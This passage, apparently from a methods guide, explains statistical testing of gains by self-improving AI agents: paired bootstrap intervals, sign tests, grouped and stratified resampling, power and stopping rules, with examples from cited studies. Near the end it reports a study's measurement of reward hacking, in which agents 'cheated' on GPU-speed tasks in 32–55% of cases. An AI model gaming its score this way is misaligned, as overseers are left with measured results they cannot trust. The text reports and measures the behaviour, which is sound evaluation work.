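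Koehn checked the method on a test set of 30,000 sentences, large enough to treat its scores as the true ones. A system that translated from Spanish into English scored 28.9, and one that translated from Danish scored 26.9. He then took 100 sets of 300 sentences each. The bootstrap interval for the Spanish system contained 28.9 in 97 of the 100 sets, close to the intended 95. With the paired comparison, he could conclude that the Spanish system was better in 65 of the sets, but the other 35 were inconclusive even though the difference was real.

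Koehn accepted a system as better if it won in 95% of the draws, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 95% interval above is stricter, because its lower end is above zero only if V1 wins in at least 97.5% of the draws. V1 wins in about 99.7%, so it passes both tests.

The method has since become routine. SacreBLEU, a program for computing BLEU scores, has offered bootstrap resampling since version 2.0, according to an update to the blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020). *Diagnosis Is Not a Policy* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 paired draws to test whether language models answer questions about company reports better when given longer extracts. On 1,147 questions, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 57 correct answers and lost 36, a net gain of 1.83 percentage points with an interval from 0.16 to 3.52. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model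 gained 49 and lost 115, a net loss of 5.75 points. The paper reports these counts beside each interval so that readers can check the calculation.

### Why pairing narrows the interval

Suppose the invented team had kept only the two totals. It would have to treat them as results from unrelated samples and add their sampling variances:

√(0.50 × 0.50/400 + 0.56 × 0.44/400) = 0.0352

The standard error is now 3.5 points instead of 2.2, and the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 12.9. Because the interval includes zero, the team could no longer conclude that V1 is better than V0, even though the test results are the same.

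The unpaired calculation ignores the fact that both versions faced the same easy and hard tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise, and most of this luck cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. The variance of the average paired difference is

[Var(V1) + Var(V0) − 2 × Cov(V1, V0)] / n

where Var is the variance of a version's scores across tasks and Cov, the covariance, measures how strongly the two sets of scores move together. Here the numerator is 0.2464 + 0.2500 − 2 × 0.155, or 0.1864. Leaving out the covariance gives 0.4964, which is 2.7 times as large. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,065 tasks per version to be as precise as the paired one with 400.

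Pairing helps less when the versions behave less alike. If their results were unrelated, V1 would on average gain 112 tasks and lose 88. The net gain would still be 24, but the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one. If V1 had instead gained 24 tasks and lost none, the interval would run from 3.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The totals are the same in all these cases, so evaluators have to store the result on every item to compute the paired interval.

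### Checking the result with an exact sign test

The sign test that REUSE applies to its candidates can also check this result, because it uses neither resampling nor a normal approximation. The results changed on 76 tasks. If the versions were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 26, in either direction, would be

2 × P(X ≥ 50) ≈ 0.008, where X is the number of heads in 76 fair coin tosses.

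A result this uneven would therefore occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, which is consistent with an interval that excludes zero. The sign test does not estimate the size of the gain, so the team should report it alongside the interval. The 0.8% is valid only for a comparison the team planned in advance. A loop that tests many proposed changes needs the stricter thresholds described earlier.

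### Tasks that share a source

Both methods so far assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 400 tasks come from 40 repositories, ten from each, and V1 has learned to use a build tool that three of those repositories require. V1 may then solve a dozen more tasks for that one reason. A different sample of repositories could easily have contained none that used the tool, so these dozen gains are much weaker evidence than a dozen unrelated ones.

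The team can allow for this by redrawing whole repositories. In step 2 of the algorithm, the program draws 40 repositories with replacement and takes all the tasks from each. If the repositories differ in size, the number of tasks varies from draw to draw, so the program divides the total difference by the number of tasks in that draw.

Survey statisticians describe the cost of grouping with the *design effect*. For groups of m tasks, the variance increases by a factor of

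1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. If the paired differences within a repository have a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and the team's interval widens from 1.8–10.2 to 0.9–11.1. The correlation looks negligible, but with ten tasks per repository it has a noticeable effect.

Strong grouping widened the range of scores in Koehn's translation data. Sets of 300 consecutive sentences, which often share a topic and style, had BLEU scores from 21 to 37. When Koehn spread each set of 300 across the whole corpus, the scores ranged only from 27 to 31.

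*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of reusing templates on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of a school math problem from one template. A small language model attempted 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score across repeated draws was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates only 51% of them contained the true score.

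Grouping tasks by repository matters less than grouping them by template. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, Qiu found that differences between repositories typically explained only 3.4% of the variation in an agent's results. After he accounted for task difficulty, the median correlation was 0.012. A paired comparison removes much of the shared difficulty, so grouping may widen a paired interval less than the interval for a single score.

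The results on the financial questions are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues redrew whole company reports, 380 in all, and their interval for the 27-billion-parameter model was 0.16 to 3.52. The formula for independent questions gives almost the same interval, 0.19 to 3.48. A self-improving agent may be different, though, because it can learn something that helps only in certain repositories, so the invented team should calculate the grouped interval and see whether it is wider.

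Redrawing groups no longer works when there are only a few of them. In Qiu's tests on 40 SWE-bench tasks, intervals from redrawing repositories were supposed to contain the agent's true score 95% of the time. They did so 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, every draw was identical, so the interval had no width and never contained the true score.

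Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the sets with few sources, this raised coverage to 93–98% for GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% for SWE-bench. It worked less well for a score that gave credit if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The invented team could estimate ρ from paired differences between earlier versions on its development tasks, if those tasks come from enough repositories.

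### Keeping the mix of tasks fixed

Some benchmarks contain a fixed number of tasks of each type, or *stratum*. Suppose a team chose 240 bug fixes, 100 new features and 60 performance improvements to match the proportions in its customers' work. For each bootstrap sample, the program should draw 240 tasks from the bug fixes, 100 from the new features and 60 from the performance improvements, then combine the three averages with fixed weights of 60%, 25% and 15%. An ordinary bootstrap would let the number of each type vary between samples, adding uncertainty that the team had removed when it designed the benchmark.

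The weights should match the target distribution even when the benchmark's mix of tasks does not. If the team had included 120 performance tasks to measure that category more precisely, its weight in the overall result should still be 15%.

*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) reports a total gain of 5.1 points over 113 tasks from three benchmarks, which contribute 65, 23 and 25 tasks. The largest benchmark gets 58% of the weight if each task counts equally, and a third if each benchmark does. A bootstrap that drew freely from all 113 tasks would include anywhere from about 15 to 31 tasks from the smallest benchmark. Researchers can get different gains and intervals from the same data by changing the weighting or the resampling method, so they should choose both before seeing the scores.

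Qiu drew sets of problems from the benchmark MATH-500. When he let the proportions of subjects and difficulty levels vary between draws, ordinary 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 58% of the time, compared with 99% when he kept the proportions fixed.

The redrawing should generally imitate how the team chose the tasks. If the team sampled 400 individual tasks at random without setting a number for each type, the program should redraw tasks the same way.

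### Repeated runs of the same version

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the team runs each version several times, it should average the runs within each task before subtracting, then resample the tasks. A task that V0 solves in one of four runs and V1 in three of four has a paired difference of +0.5.

The variance of the average difference then has two parts:

[τ² + (σ₀² + σ₁²)/k] / n

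Here τ² is the variance between tasks in the true difference, σ₀² and σ₁² are the run-to-run variances of the two versions within a task, and k is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the part that comes from run-to-run variance.

Suppose 8% of verdicts change when the team reruns a version, as with V0 earlier. For a task with pass probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single run. Each version therefore contributes a variance of 0.04, so run-to-run variation accounts for 0.08 of the total 0.186. With one run per version, the margin of error is 4.2 points. Four runs per version would reduce it to about 3.5 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 3.2 points, because the team would still have only 400 tasks.

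If the team counted four runs of 400 tasks as 1,600 independent tasks, it would calculate a margin of 2.1 points instead of 3.5. The extra runs give more information about those 400 tasks but none about other tasks in the target distribution.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) follows the correct procedure. It describes a loop that improves the software around a frozen language model, runs every task three times and tests the differences between task averages. The researchers estimated that if they relied on a single run and accepted any higher score, a change with no effect would pass about 60% of the time and would appear to add at least 3 points about a quarter of the time.

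A bootstrap over tasks accounts for run-to-run variation that affects each task separately, even with only one run per version, because that variation is already part of the observed differences. It doesn't account for anything that affects many tasks at once, such as a slow server on the day the team tested V1. Such shifts can only be detected by repeatedly measuring an unchanged control. In the same study, the improved agent gained 15.5 points on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. The reported test statistic of 6.44 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, but the unchanged agent's score had once moved by about 9 points between runs. The 15.5-point gain is still convincing given a shift of that size, but a 6-point gain would not have been, even if its interval excluded zero.

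### Rerunning the improvement process

The interval from 1.8 to 10.2 applies only to V0 and V1. A claim about what the improvement process usually achieves also has to account for the variation between restarts from V0.

Suppose the true gains from separate restarts have a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining this with the 2.16-point standard error from the tasks gives a combined standard error of √(2.16² + 2²), or 2.9 points. The interval for the process's average gain, based on a single run, would be 0.2 to 11.8 points. But the team cannot estimate that standard deviation from one run, however it resamples the tasks.

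*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of evidence. Its system repeatedly edits an agent's prompts, tools and control code while the language model stays fixed. To limit overfitting, the system allows fewer edits per proposal as the run proceeds, rejects changes that refer to particular benchmark tasks, and requires larger gains from changes that make the agent more expensive to run. The researchers improved one agent on each of three benchmarks, covering terminal tasks, legal work and engineering design, and then also tested the resulting agents on other benchmarks.

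They compared each final agent with its starting version using a paired bootstrap with 10,000 draws, resampling tasks rather than individual runs. The intervals for all nine gains were above zero. The gain was 6.0 points (interval 4.3 to 9.3) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the system had used to select its changes, and 1.8 points (1.1 to 4.0) on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used.

Xia and colleagues then repeated each search from the same starting agent, with the same tasks and budget. The agents from the second searches also beat the starting agents on all nine sets of tasks. Their scores were within 0.6 points of the first results on eight sets and 1.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench. The researchers conclude that the path a search happens to take affects the final score less than the choice of evaluation tasks.

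This is better evidence than most studies provide, but it supports that conclusion only weakly. The nine comparisons come from three pairs of searches, since the same agent took several tests. Even if gains varied between searches with a standard deviation of 2 points, two searches would produce gains within 0.6 points of each other about one time in six. Running a third and fourth search in each domain would improve the estimate of this variation much more than adding more bootstrap draws.

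The published intervals also look odd because, in all nine, the upper end is further from the measured gain than the lower end. On APEX-Agents, which scores 480 office tasks as pass or fail, the gain was 3.7 points and the interval ran from 1.4 to 7.5. Averages of several hundred paired pass/fail results should vary almost symmetrically, so an interval of that width should run from about 0.7 to 6.8. Centering all nine intervals on their measured gains would leave eight above zero. The exception is Frontier-Eng, an engineering benchmark with 47 tasks, where some asymmetry is less surprising. The main finding probably holds, but the exact limits need checking against the results for individual tasks.

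### Too few items or too few changes

The bootstrap treats the available tasks as representative of the target distribution. A handful of tasks represents that distribution poorly, so the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several types of interval on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Because they generated the data, they knew the true scores and could count how often each type of interval contained them. For a single model with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, contained the true score 92.5% of the time. On smaller sets they contained it less often, and bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely.

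The table summarizes which methods held up.

| Quantity to estimate | Intervals too narrow on small sets | Methods that held up |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | Normal approximation, bootstrap | Wilson interval, Bayesian interval |
| One model's score on grouped questions | Normal approximation, even when corrected for grouping; bootstrap | Bayesian interval from a model that includes the groups |
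| Difference between two models on separate questions | Normal approximation | Bayesian interval |
| Difference between two models on the same questions | Normal approximation and bootstrap, even when paired | Bayesian interval from a model of the paired results |

The *Wilson interval* is a confidence interval for proportions that remains sensible near 0% and 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the normal approximation gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

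A *Bayesian interval* starts from a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each possible true score was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every score from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. They also assume that paired results from two models are probably positively correlated. They provide short programs for the calculations.

Their main simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian methods because the researchers drew the true scores from the same prior that those methods assume. They therefore repeated the tests with models that were likely to be very good or very bad. The Bayesian intervals became less accurate but generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

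The 76 changes among the 400 tasks are enough for the bootstrap, the normal approximation and the sign test to agree on V0 and V1, so these concerns are no reason to distrust that interval. But even a large benchmark can have too few changes for the bootstrap interval to be reliable. Suppose a later version gained 4 of the 400 tasks and lost none. The bootstrap interval for this 1-point gain would run from 0.25 to 2.0 points, which excludes zero. An exact sign test, however, gives a 12.5% probability that all four changes would go in the same direction by chance.

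The sign test's caution is justified because the bootstrap resamples only the observed differences, so when no tasks were lost, no resample can show a regression. A two-sided sign test needs at least six changed tasks to reach the 5% level, and with only six, all must change in the same direction. The self-improving agents mentioned earlier, with held-out sets of four cases, could not reach that level even by going from solving none to solving all four.

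If no task's result changes between the two versions, every paired difference is zero and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. This interval is too narrow, because the versions could still differ on tasks outside the sample. The *rule of three*, a quick approximation, gives a more reasonable limit. If an event did not occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With 400 tasks, the result could change on up to about 0.75% of tasks in the target distribution, so the true difference in success rate could be as large as about 0.75 percentage points in either direction.

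Hu and colleagues got such an interval when they compared how often longer extracts corrected a model's wrong answers when the extracts contained all the necessary evidence and when they did not. A small Gemma model corrected none of 102 answers in one group and none of 124 in the other, so the bootstrap interval for the difference was exactly zero to zero, which the researchers describe as degenerate. By the rule of three, the true rates could have been as high as 2.9% and 2.4%.

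When the test set is small, an inconclusive result is often the correct one. The study of self-evolving harnesses found a gain of 5.1 points on 26 SWE-bench tasks, with a test statistic of 0.78, which corresponds to an interval from about −8 to 18 points. The researchers called the result preliminary and did not count it as a success, although the same agent had gained 13.9 points on its 101 training tasks.

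### Errors that resampling cannot correct

Every method in this section estimates the effect of chance in choosing tasks or running the agent. Resampling cannot correct for leaked tasks, because they appear in the redrawn samples too. Suppose V1 solved 20 of its 50 gained tasks only because the solutions had reached its training data. Without the leak, it would have gained 30 tasks and lost 26, an improvement of 1 point. The bootstrap would still give an interval of about 1.8 to 10.2, which excludes the real improvement. Using ten times as many tasks with the same share of leaks would only narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate.

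Unrepresentative tasks cause the same problem. In one experiment, Xia and colleagues removed the limits on their search and had it optimize for 120 legal tasks. The agent gained 3.4 points on those tasks and 2.0 points on 40 held-out tasks from the same benchmark, but only 0.6 points on average across three benchmarks of other office work. Redrawing the 120 legal tasks could show how precisely the researchers had measured the 3.4-point gain, but they had to test the agent on other work to find out that it had barely improved there.

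## Testing for improvement across several time points

The interval for V0 and V1 covers only the first three months of the invented agent's development. The team has four measurements, each higher than the last. The agent therefore seems to be improving steadily, though whether the data support that depends on what "steadily" means.

| Comparison | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Difference (points) | 95% interval | One-sided p-value | One-sided lower limit |
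|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 to V1 | 50 | 26 | +6.0 | 1.8 to 10.2 | 0.004 | 2.4 |
| V1 to V2 | 36 | 28 | +2.0 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 0.19 | −1.3 |
| V2 to V3 | 48 | 24 | +6.0 | 1.9 to 10.1 | 0.003 | 2.5 |
| V0 to V3 | 88 | 32 | +14.0 | 8.8 to 19.2 | below 0.000001 | 9.6 |

The p-values come from the sign test, this time counting only splits in the later version's favor. The last column gives the value 1.645 standard errors below the measured difference. The team can rule out any true difference below this value at the one-sided 5% level.

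### Four claims and their null hypotheses

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the statement that the data have to contradict before the team can make its claim. In the table, θ0 to θ3 are the success rates of V0 to V3 over the whole target distribution.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Result for the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| The last version beats the first | θ3 ≤ θ0 | Rejected |
| Every step is a rise | At least one version is no better than the one before it | Not rejected, because of V1 to V2 |
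| There is an upward trend | A straight line fitted to θ0, θ1, θ2 and θ3 is flat or falls | Rejected |
| No step is a fall of more than 3 points | At least one version is more than 3 points worse than the one before it | Rejected |

If every step is a rise, the other three claims are also true, but none of them implies that every step is a rise. An agent that scored 50%, 64%, 50% and 64% would have a higher final score and an upward trend, even though its score fell 14 points between the second and third versions. A team reporting on nine months of work may only need to compare V3 with V0, while customers who install every new version have more reason to care about falls.

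The team has to choose the 3-point margin before it sees the scores, because otherwise it could find a margin to fit any result. For example, the lower limit for the step from V1 to V2 is −1.3, so a team that chose afterwards could set the margin at 1.5 points and claim to have ruled out any larger fall.

Chen and colleagues found 45 studies that claimed accumulating gains. Of these, 27 evaluated the claim across rounds or checkpoints, and 6 of those 27 had only partly separated the evaluation from development. Only 7 of the 45 reported development and held-out scores for the same rounds, which readers need to see whether the two moved together.

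### Resampling all four versions together

The three steps share data. V2's score is the end of one step and the start of the next, so if V2 scored low by chance, the step from V1 looks too small and the step to V3 looks too large. To allow for this, the team needs each task's results for all four versions. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | V2 and V3 solved | Only V2 solved | Only V3 solved | Neither solved |
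|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 and V1 solved | 146 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Only V0 solved | 9 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Only V1 solved | 34 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither solved | 19 | 6 | 30 | 95 |

All four versions solved 146 of the tasks and none solved 95. The other 159 changed at least once.

*Joint resampling* extends the paired bootstrap to a series. The program draws a sample of 400 tasks with replacement, keeping all four scores for each task. From each sample, it calculates every step, the total gain and the slope. The steps then add up to the total in every sample, as they do in the real data. If the program drew a separate sample for each step, V2 would have one score when compared with V1 and another when compared with V3. Treating the three steps as independent would give the total gain a standard error of 3.6 points instead of the correct 2.65.

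The same records show which old abilities the agent has lost. Ren and colleagues recommend tracking failures on tasks that earlier versions solved. V3 fails 32 of the 200 tasks that V0 solved. About half of these losses could be chance, because if 8% of verdicts change when the team reruns V0, as assumed earlier, V0 itself would fail about 16 of the 200 on a rerun.

### Intervals that hold for the whole series

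Each 95% interval in the first table has a 5% chance of missing the true difference, and the chance that at least one of the three step intervals misses is about 14%. A chart with separate 95% intervals around each point therefore gives less than 95% confidence in the series as a whole, and that confidence falls as points are added. In *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), which covers experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time, separate 95% intervals contained the whole curve of effects over eight periods only about 63–68% of the time.

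A *simultaneous confidence band* is a set of intervals widened to give a 95% chance that all of them contain their true values. The team can calculate one from the joint resamples, using a procedure that *Efficient estimation of subgroup treatment effects using multi-source data* (2024) applies to medical subgroups.

1. In each resample, measure how far each difference has moved from its original value, in standard errors, ignoring the sign.
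2. Record the largest of these movements.
3. Find the value that 95% of the recorded movements do not exceed.
4. Extend every interval by that many standard errors on each side, in place of the usual 1.96.

Statisticians call the result a *sup-t band*. For the three steps, the multiplier is about 2.38, and the interval for the step from V1 to V2 widens from [−1.9, 5.9] to about [−2.8, 6.8]. The intervals for the other two steps still exclude zero.

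A Bonferroni correction for three intervals gives a multiplier of 2.39, so resampling barely narrows the intervals here. *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (2025) explains that resampling helps more when the estimates are strongly correlated. Improvements measured from V0 are strongly correlated because they all share the random error in V0's score. Their multiplier is about 2.33, and the bands are 1.0 to 11.0 points for V1, 2.3 to 13.7 for V2 and 7.8 to 20.2 for V3. The team can therefore state, with 95% confidence in the whole statement, that all three later versions are better than V0, but it still cannot state that V2 is better than V1.

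### When several tests need a correction

To claim that at least one step was an improvement, the team needs a Bonferroni correction, because each extra step is another chance of a false positive, as is each extra candidate in a loop that tests many. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns of the same risk in clinical trials that measure several outcomes. With three steps, the team should test each at 5%/3, or about 1.7%. The steps from V0 to V1 and from V2 to V3 both pass at that threshold.

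The claim "every step was a rise" needs no such correction. It is false if even one step is flat or a fall, and the team would make it wrongly only if that step passed its test. A one-sided test at the 5% level passes such a step at most 5% of the time. The other steps must pass too, which can only make the error less likely. If two independent steps were both flat, both would pass only 0.25% of the time. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the general form of this result and notes that it makes the joint test conservative.

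The step from V1 to V2 has a p-value of 0.19, so the team cannot claim a rise at every step, however strong the other two results are. With 64 tasks whose results changed, V2 would have needed 40 gains and 24 losses to pass, a net rise of 4 points.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) apply both rules at the music-streaming company Spotify in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. A product change has to improve at least one "success" metric, so the company corrects the significance level for the number of success metrics. For every "guardrail" metric, a test must also show that the metric has not fallen by more than a set margin. The guardrail tests need no such correction.

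The 3-point margin works like a Spotify guardrail, and each step has to pass a one-sided test against a fall of 3 points. The step from V1 to V2 comes closest to failing. Its estimated change of +2.0 points is 5 points, or 2.5 standard errors, above a 3-point fall (p ≈ 0.006). The team can therefore rule out a fall of more than 3 points at any step, at the one-sided 5% level, even though it cannot show that V2 improved on V1.

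### The share of resamples in the right order

About 82% of the joint resamples put the versions in the order V0 < V1 < V2 < V3. This does not mean that the p-value for "every step was a rise" is 18%, or that the claim has an 82% probability of being true.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. The resamples come from the observed data, in which V2 already leads V1 by 2 points, so they show how the results would vary if that lead were real. To simulate the null hypothesis, the program would have to shift the differences between V1 and V2 so that they averaged zero.

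For a single comparison, the share of resamples with the wrong sign is usually close to the one-sided p-value, because the spread of the resamples is roughly symmetric. The 18% is close to 0.19 because only one of the three steps is in doubt. Suppose instead that each of three independent steps had a p-value of 4%. All three would pass, so the team could claim a rise at every step. But only about 0.96³, or 88%, of resamples would be in the right order, and a team that treated the remaining 12% as a p-value would wrongly drop the claim. With 12 such steps, the share in the right order would fall to 61%.

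A high share can also look more convincing than it is. If V2 were exactly as good as V1, and the steps before and after that pair were large, more than half of the resamples would still be in the right order in about half of such experiments, and more than 82% would be in roughly one in six. Yet a share of 82% would look like overwhelming evidence if it were compared with the 1 in 24 chance that four random scores come out in rising order.

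### Trend tests

The *Mann–Kendall test* is a common way to look for a trend. It counts the pairs of time points in which the later score is higher. The invented series has four time points, which make six pairs, and the later score is higher in all six. The p-value is the probability of a count at least this high if every order of the scores were equally likely. Only one of the 24 possible orders rises throughout, so the one-sided p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%.

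No series of four points can give a smaller p-value. The test uses only the order of the scores and ignores how uncertain each one is, so scores of 200, 201, 202 and 203 tasks would also give 4.2%, even though differences of one task in 400 are noise. If V2 had solved 223 tasks instead of 232, just below V1's 224, the p-value would jump to 17%, although the evidence for an overall rise would be unchanged.

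The Mann–Kendall test's null hypothesis also fits self-improving systems badly. Each version inherits the code or weights of the one before, so if a loop made random changes, each score would be equally likely to be higher or lower than the last. Three rises in a row would then have a probability of 1 in 8, three times the 1 in 24 that the test assumes.

Fitting a straight line to the scores uses their size as well as their order. For four equally spaced measurements, the least-squares slope is

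slope = 0.3 × (S3 − S0) + 0.1 × (S2 − S1)

where S0 to S3 are the scores of V0 to V3. The invented agent's slope is 0.3 × 14 + 0.1 × 2, or 4.4 points every three months. Ordinary regression would estimate its uncertainty from how far the four points lie from the line, which leaves very little to work with and gives a standard error of zero if they happen to line up. The joint resamples give a standard error of 0.86 points, based on all 400 tasks, and an interval from 2.7 to 6.1. This supports an upward trend.

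For such a short series, the slope depends mostly on the difference between V3 and V0, so it adds little to a direct comparison of the two. It can still disagree with that comparison. Scores of 50%, 40%, 62% and 49% have an upward slope of 1.9 points per step, although the last version is worse than the first. A team that has promised users a better product should therefore test V3 against V0 directly. The slope becomes more useful with ten or twenty measurements, when no single version has much influence on it. For long series, *Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends* (2018) estimates a smooth curve instead of a straight line, with bands wide enough that about 95% of the resampled curves stay inside them across all the chosen dates.

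None of these methods can show whether the trend will continue, or whether rerunning the improvement process would produce a similar one.

### How many tasks a series needs

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real improvement. If V2 is truly 2 points better than V1 and their results differ on 16% of tasks, a benchmark of 400 tasks gives the team only a 26% chance of detecting the improvement. The inconclusive result for that step was therefore likely from the start.

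For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of tasks is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the true difference and q is the share of tasks whose result changes. With δ = 0.02 and q = 0.16, n is about 2,470. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number. With 400 tasks, the smallest step that the team could expect to detect 80% of the time is about 5 points.

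Showing three such steps at once is harder, because every test has to pass. With 2,470 tasks, each test has 80% power, so if the tests were independent, their combined power would be 0.8³, or 51%. The negative correlation between neighboring steps lowers this slightly. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that a rule requiring every test to pass needs a correction for power, though not for false positives. If the team divides its 20% risk of a miss equally among the three steps, each test needs 93.3% power.

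| What the team wants to show with 80% power | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| A total gain of 6 points, if 30% of results change | 510 |
| No fall of more than 3 points at any of three steps, if the agent stays the same and 16% change at each | 1,760 |
| One rise of 2 points, if 16% change | 2,470 |
| Three rises of 2 points in a row, if 16% change at each | 3,950 |

The first and last rows can describe the same agent, since three gains of 2 points add up to 6. Proving each gain separately takes nearly eight times as many tasks as proving the total. Most teams would do better to measure the total gain well, check for large drops, and avoid claiming that the agent improved at every step.

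Repeated runs can replace some of the tasks. If half of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same version, as assumed earlier, averaging four runs per task would reduce the 2,470 tasks to about 1,540. But that takes about 6,200 agent runs per version, so it makes sense only if good tasks are scarcer than computing time.

### Setting the dates and the stopping rule in advance

The calculations so far assume that the measurement times don't depend on the scores. Measuring at months 8, 9 and 10 and reporting only the best result inflates the score, just as picking the best of three agents does. Postponing the month 9 measurement because an informal trial went badly has the same effect.

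Choosing when to stop measuring based on the results does more damage. A team might measure an agent every quarter, planning to stop when a new version beats the previous one at the 5% level. If the agent had stopped improving after month 3, the chance of at least one false success over eight quarters would be about 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The team would stop after that false success, so the published series would end on a rise. Stopping early also hides later regressions, which are common. For example, Chen and colleagues list a system called DA-RSIR that performed best at its fourth round.

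Ren and colleagues therefore want evaluators to specify the checkpoints and stopping rules and to report every score in the series, not just the peak. The invented team could commit in writing to measuring the version in service at noon on the first day of months 0, 3, 6 and 9, publishing all four results, and not adding or skipping a date because of a score. If a measurement has to be late, the team should record the actual date and use it to calculate the slope. The team should also state the main claim, the margin for a fall and the statistical tests in its plan.

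Sealing the scores until month 9, as recommended earlier, also prevents anyone from stopping when the scores look good. A team that needs to be able to stop early can use a sequential test, which is designed for this but requires stronger evidence.

### The research agents that Weco AI measured at three points

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, which the company Weco AI published in September 2026, is a good example of a short series. Weco AI's system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an AI agent that does machine-learning research. In an eight-day run, AIDE² made 99 proposals and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade it used to select proposals rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

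The selection grade is poor evidence for the sustained trend the researchers describe, because AIDE² always keeps the agent with the highest grade so far, so the series could never fall. The number of accepted proposals is not strong evidence either. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop would accept an average of 4.2 of its 99 proposals even if none of them helped. The researchers' other two runs accepted two and four, bringing the average over all three runs to 4.3.

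The external tests are much more convincing. The researchers tested the starting agent (AIDE₀), the best agent from the first half of the run (AIDE₄₇) and the final agent (AIDE₈₅) on four benchmarks that had not influenced the selection. ALE-Bench contains optimization problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions. In FML-Bench, agents improve research codebases. In WeatherBench 2, they had to improve a physics-based weather-forecasting model, a kind of work absent from the selection tasks. The table gives each score with its standard error, and higher scores are better.

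| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 | 10 | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 |
| MLE-Bench | 22 | 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 |
| FML-Bench | 18 | 3 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |

The last agent beat the first on all four benchmarks. Without the results for each task, only an unpaired comparison is possible, but the gains on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are still between 3.4 and 7.4 standard errors. WeatherBench 2 is harder to judge because it has only one task and three runs. Both improved agents found largely the same successful changes in all three runs, while AIDE₀ reached a comparable solution in at most one. If it did so in one, a split this favorable to an improved agent would occur by chance 20%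 of the time.

The scores did not rise at every step. AIDE₄₇ did better than AIDE₈₅ on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. The researchers expected some reversals among strong agents, because AIDE² selected agents by their average score over a mixed set of tasks. Chance could explain both falls, since each is smaller than one standard error of the difference. The gain on FML-Bench in the second half of the run is also well within the noise, so ALE-Bench is the only one of the four with good evidence of a rise at both steps.

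A test with a margin is more informative about the fall on MLE-Bench, where the score is the average share of human competitors that the agent outperformed. The one-sided lower limit for the change from AIDE₄₇ to AIDE₈₅ is a fall of about 2.8 percentage points, so AIDE₈₅ has probably kept at least part of the 5.2 points that AIDE₄₇ had gained. The three checkpoints do not isolate the effects of individual rewrites, because five of the seven rewrites came between AIDE₀ and AIDE₄₇ and the other two came after AIDE₄₇.

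The researchers also measured *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the real aim. They asked the agents to write faster programs for graphics processors, then used the programs in real training runs to check whether they were still faster. By this measure, AIDE₀ cheated in 55% of 38 cases, AIDE₄₇ in 39% and AIDE₈₅ in 32%. The rate fell at both steps, but the second drop was only three cases. Even if only those three cases changed, all three would go in the right direction by chance one time in eight.

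## How a frozen benchmark can mislead

A team can seal its benchmark, run it the same way every time and analyze the scores correctly, and still misjudge its system's progress. Later versions of the system may solve every task, the solutions may become public, users may start asking for different work, and some items may have been faulty from the start. Some of these problems hide real progress and others exaggerate it, so the team has to work out which ones it has.

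### Running out of tasks to fail

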